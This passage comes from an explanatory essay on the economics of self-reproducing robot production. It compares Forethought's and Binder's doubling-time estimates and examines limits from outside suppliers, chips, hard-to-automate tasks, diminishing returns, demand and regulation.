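The other method estimates how long a robot takes to earn back its cost. A robot that works three times as many hours as a manual worker, at twice the usual productivity, does $240,000 of work a year, so it earns back a $100,000 cost in five months. But that $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of a factory that may last ten years. If factories have to double every year along with the robots, each robot's cost must include a much larger share. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then halves it because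 AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

Forethought's and Binder's calculations are not fully independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the capital method, and both calculations use American capital accounts. Forethought also calls its work a rough research note, and gives the first doubling time as about a year in one place and a few years in another.

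In the first of the three stages Forethought forecasts, AI directs human workers. In the second, robot factories run without people and reproduce. Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots become easier to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, an endless series of doublings would fit into about five years, so the pattern must stop at some point. Forethought based its range on cost records in other industries, but humanoid prices have fallen more slowly lately. At the recent rate of about 8% per doubling of shipments, halving the price would take about eight doublings.

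The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. Forethought notes that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and suggests on that basis that the robot stock could eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison shows that rapid reproduction is physically possible for something with a brain, but it is very weak evidence about machines that would also have to make chips and steel.

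### When one part comes from outside

Both estimates treat the whole economy as the self-reproducing system, so it has no outside suppliers. An actual robot industry has them, and a single supplier can determine the industry's long-run growth rate.

Suppose that robot makers produce 10,000 robots a year and that their output doubles annually. Each robot needs a bought-in part, whose makers produce enough for 500,000 robots a year and expand by 15% annually. For several years the part is plentiful. Demand catches up with supply after T years, when

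10,000 × 2ᵀ = 500,000 × 1.15ᵀ,

T = ln 50 / (ln 2 − ln 1.15) = 7.1 years.

By then the industry makes about 1.3 million robots a year. After that, its output grows at the same rate as the supply of the part, 15% a year, and doubles only every five years. In year 15 it makes about 4 million robots, while an industry with no outside supplier would make 328 million.

Starting with ten times as many parts would delay the limit by only about four years, and redesigning the robot to need half as many would delay it by 15 months. Neither change would affect growth afterwards. If the suppliers grew by 30% a year instead of 15%, the industry would reach the limit after nine years, and output would then double every 2.6 years. To keep doubling annually, robot makers would have to eliminate the part or bring its production into their own loop.

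The 15% growth rate is only an illustration. Laifual has recently expanded its reducer capacity much faster, while the supply of a metal that depends on new mines could easily grow more slowly. The seven-year delay shows more generally that an industry can grow exponentially for a long time before a missing part has any visible effect.

Economic theory also has an exact counterpart to closure, the "self-replication condition" for robot production in Ray and Mookherjee's *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (2021). It requires that, if ordinary machinery became almost free, robots could produce a unit of robot work while using up less than a unit of it. In one example, they use up 1/(2ν) units, where ν is how much of a task one unit of robot work completes. If ν is 0.8, robots use 0.625 units to produce one, which leaves a surplus. If ν is 0.4, they use 1.25, so they cannot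 sustain their own production however cheap machinery becomes, and the example economy has no long-run growth.

A similar test applies to the hypothetical humanoid, which has to do more work in its lifetime than it takes to build. For sustained growth, Ray and Mookherjee require the condition to hold for at least one capital good in an essential sector and for all the robots that directly or indirectly help to make that good, but not throughout the economy.

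### Scarce products inside broad averages

An input-output table can hide a scarce product inside a broad industry. Binder's 398 industries cover millions of products, and his capital data have only about 70 groups. The blended robot industry has no separate entry for strain wave gears or rare-earth magnets.

For the United States, tables with 45 industries gave a growth rate of 0.54 a year, while tables with 398 industries gave 0.61. Coarse data therefore don't necessarily overstate growth, although the two calculations also used different capital data. A more serious limitation is that all these tables record purchases in ordinary years, which don't show how quickly an industry could expand.

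How much a shortage matters depends on whether a higher price brings more supply. Suppose a part accounts for one cent of every dollar of output. In the one-product formula, a tenfold rise in its price would raise A from 0.5 to 0.59 and lower growth from 0.61 to 0.49, which is bearable. But if no price could make its supply grow faster than 15% a year, growth would eventually fall to about 0.14. Binder's method accounts well for the price rise but not for a supply limit that no price can lift. The shortages of magnets and cheap chips show that such a limit can last for months, but they are too short to show that it could last for decades.

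### Chips as the limit

Advanced chips are perhaps the most likely product to fall into the second case. New plants take years to build and depend on a few suppliers of very complex machines. The usual reply is that chips are a small share of the capital in a self-reproducing economy, so the economy could build far more plants than it currently needs. For example, if a plant takes two years to build and demand doubles every year, builders have to plan for four times today's demand.

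The size of the problem depends mainly on how much computing a robot needs. At Binder's central figure, a million robots working at the same time would need about 33,000 servers, or $14,000 of data-centre capital per robot. A hundred times as much computing would raise that to $1.4 million, and chips would dominate the calculation. These estimates combine an observed server price with an assumed computing requirement for AI systems that do not exist yet. Computing costs for a given level of ability have been falling fast, which favours Binder's side.

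### Tasks that resist automation

People may still have to do some tasks even if robots learn nearly all the others. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. If production doubled every 1.2 years, that growth would take about five years.

The arithmetic is sound if "one in twenty" refers to hours of work and if people can switch jobs. A former accountant could probably learn to thread cables, but learning to repair chip-making equipment would take much longer. Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks before the twentyfold growth ends, but this is a guess. If they don't, growth would fall to the rate at which the human workforce expands or becomes more productive.

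*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a growth model around such tasks, which it calls weak links. Every task is essential, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. With 20 equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, if machines do ten times as much of 19 tasks and the last stays the same, output rises only 6.9-fold. Even unlimited amounts of the 19 tasks would raise output no more than 20-fold.

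Binder allows the same ceiling, which would be higher if people moved to the remaining task. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how soon machines remove weak links. Jones and Tonetti let automation spread gradually, as machines become cheaper than people at one task after another. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026) argues more generally in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up greatly only after the vast majority of weak links have gone.

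These dates rest partly on the two economists' historical accounts, in which machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then. But the economists identified which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic". Both scenarios also base their pace on past machines, and an AI that learned many physical jobs at once would break that pattern.

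In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor disputes this. The fastest scenario in Jones's paper has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, a doubling every 5.7 years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, a doubling every 2.6 years, because they think automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output without converting it into income. If machines became abundant and almost free while people spent their money on human care and entertainment, factory output could double every year or two while measured income grew much more slowly. Physical output is the better measure for estimating how many robots the world could build.

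### Diminishing returns, demand and politics

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) argues that many forecasts of explosive growth assume that doubling capital, including robots and AI workers, doubles output. If output rises by even slightly less, growth eventually fades.

How soon growth fades depends on how quickly returns to capital diminish. If output rises with capital to the power of 0.9, output per unit of capital halves after ten doublings of the capital stock, a roughly thousandfold increase. With a power of 0.5, it halves after two doublings. Binder's model assumes constant returns, which is reasonable for manufacturing because a second identical factory with identical supplies should make as much as the first. Ores and fuel are the obvious exceptions, and he tests those separately.

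The Foundation for American Innovation also cites evidence that research is getting harder, with research productivity in the United States halving every 13 years. This is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on continued invention, as Forethought's does in its later stages. It does not affect Binder's estimate of the growth rate, which assumes no new technology after full automation, but it could delay full automation.

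Another question in the same critique is who would buy all the output, since factories make no profit when production runs far ahead of consumption. Binder expects firms and governments to keep investing because those that consume more fall behind their rivals. An arms race would fit that description, but a commercial robot industry would still need customers, and humanoid makers can already build more robots than they sell.

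Regulation could also slow or stop growth. Binder doubts that growth would stop everywhere, because a state or country that banned robots would lose the industry and its profits to a more permissive neighbour. This is a political judgement that tables of industrial purchases cannot test. The argument also holds only if the neighbour can get the parts. A country that welcomed robots but lost access to Chinese magnets would first have to build its own magnet plants.
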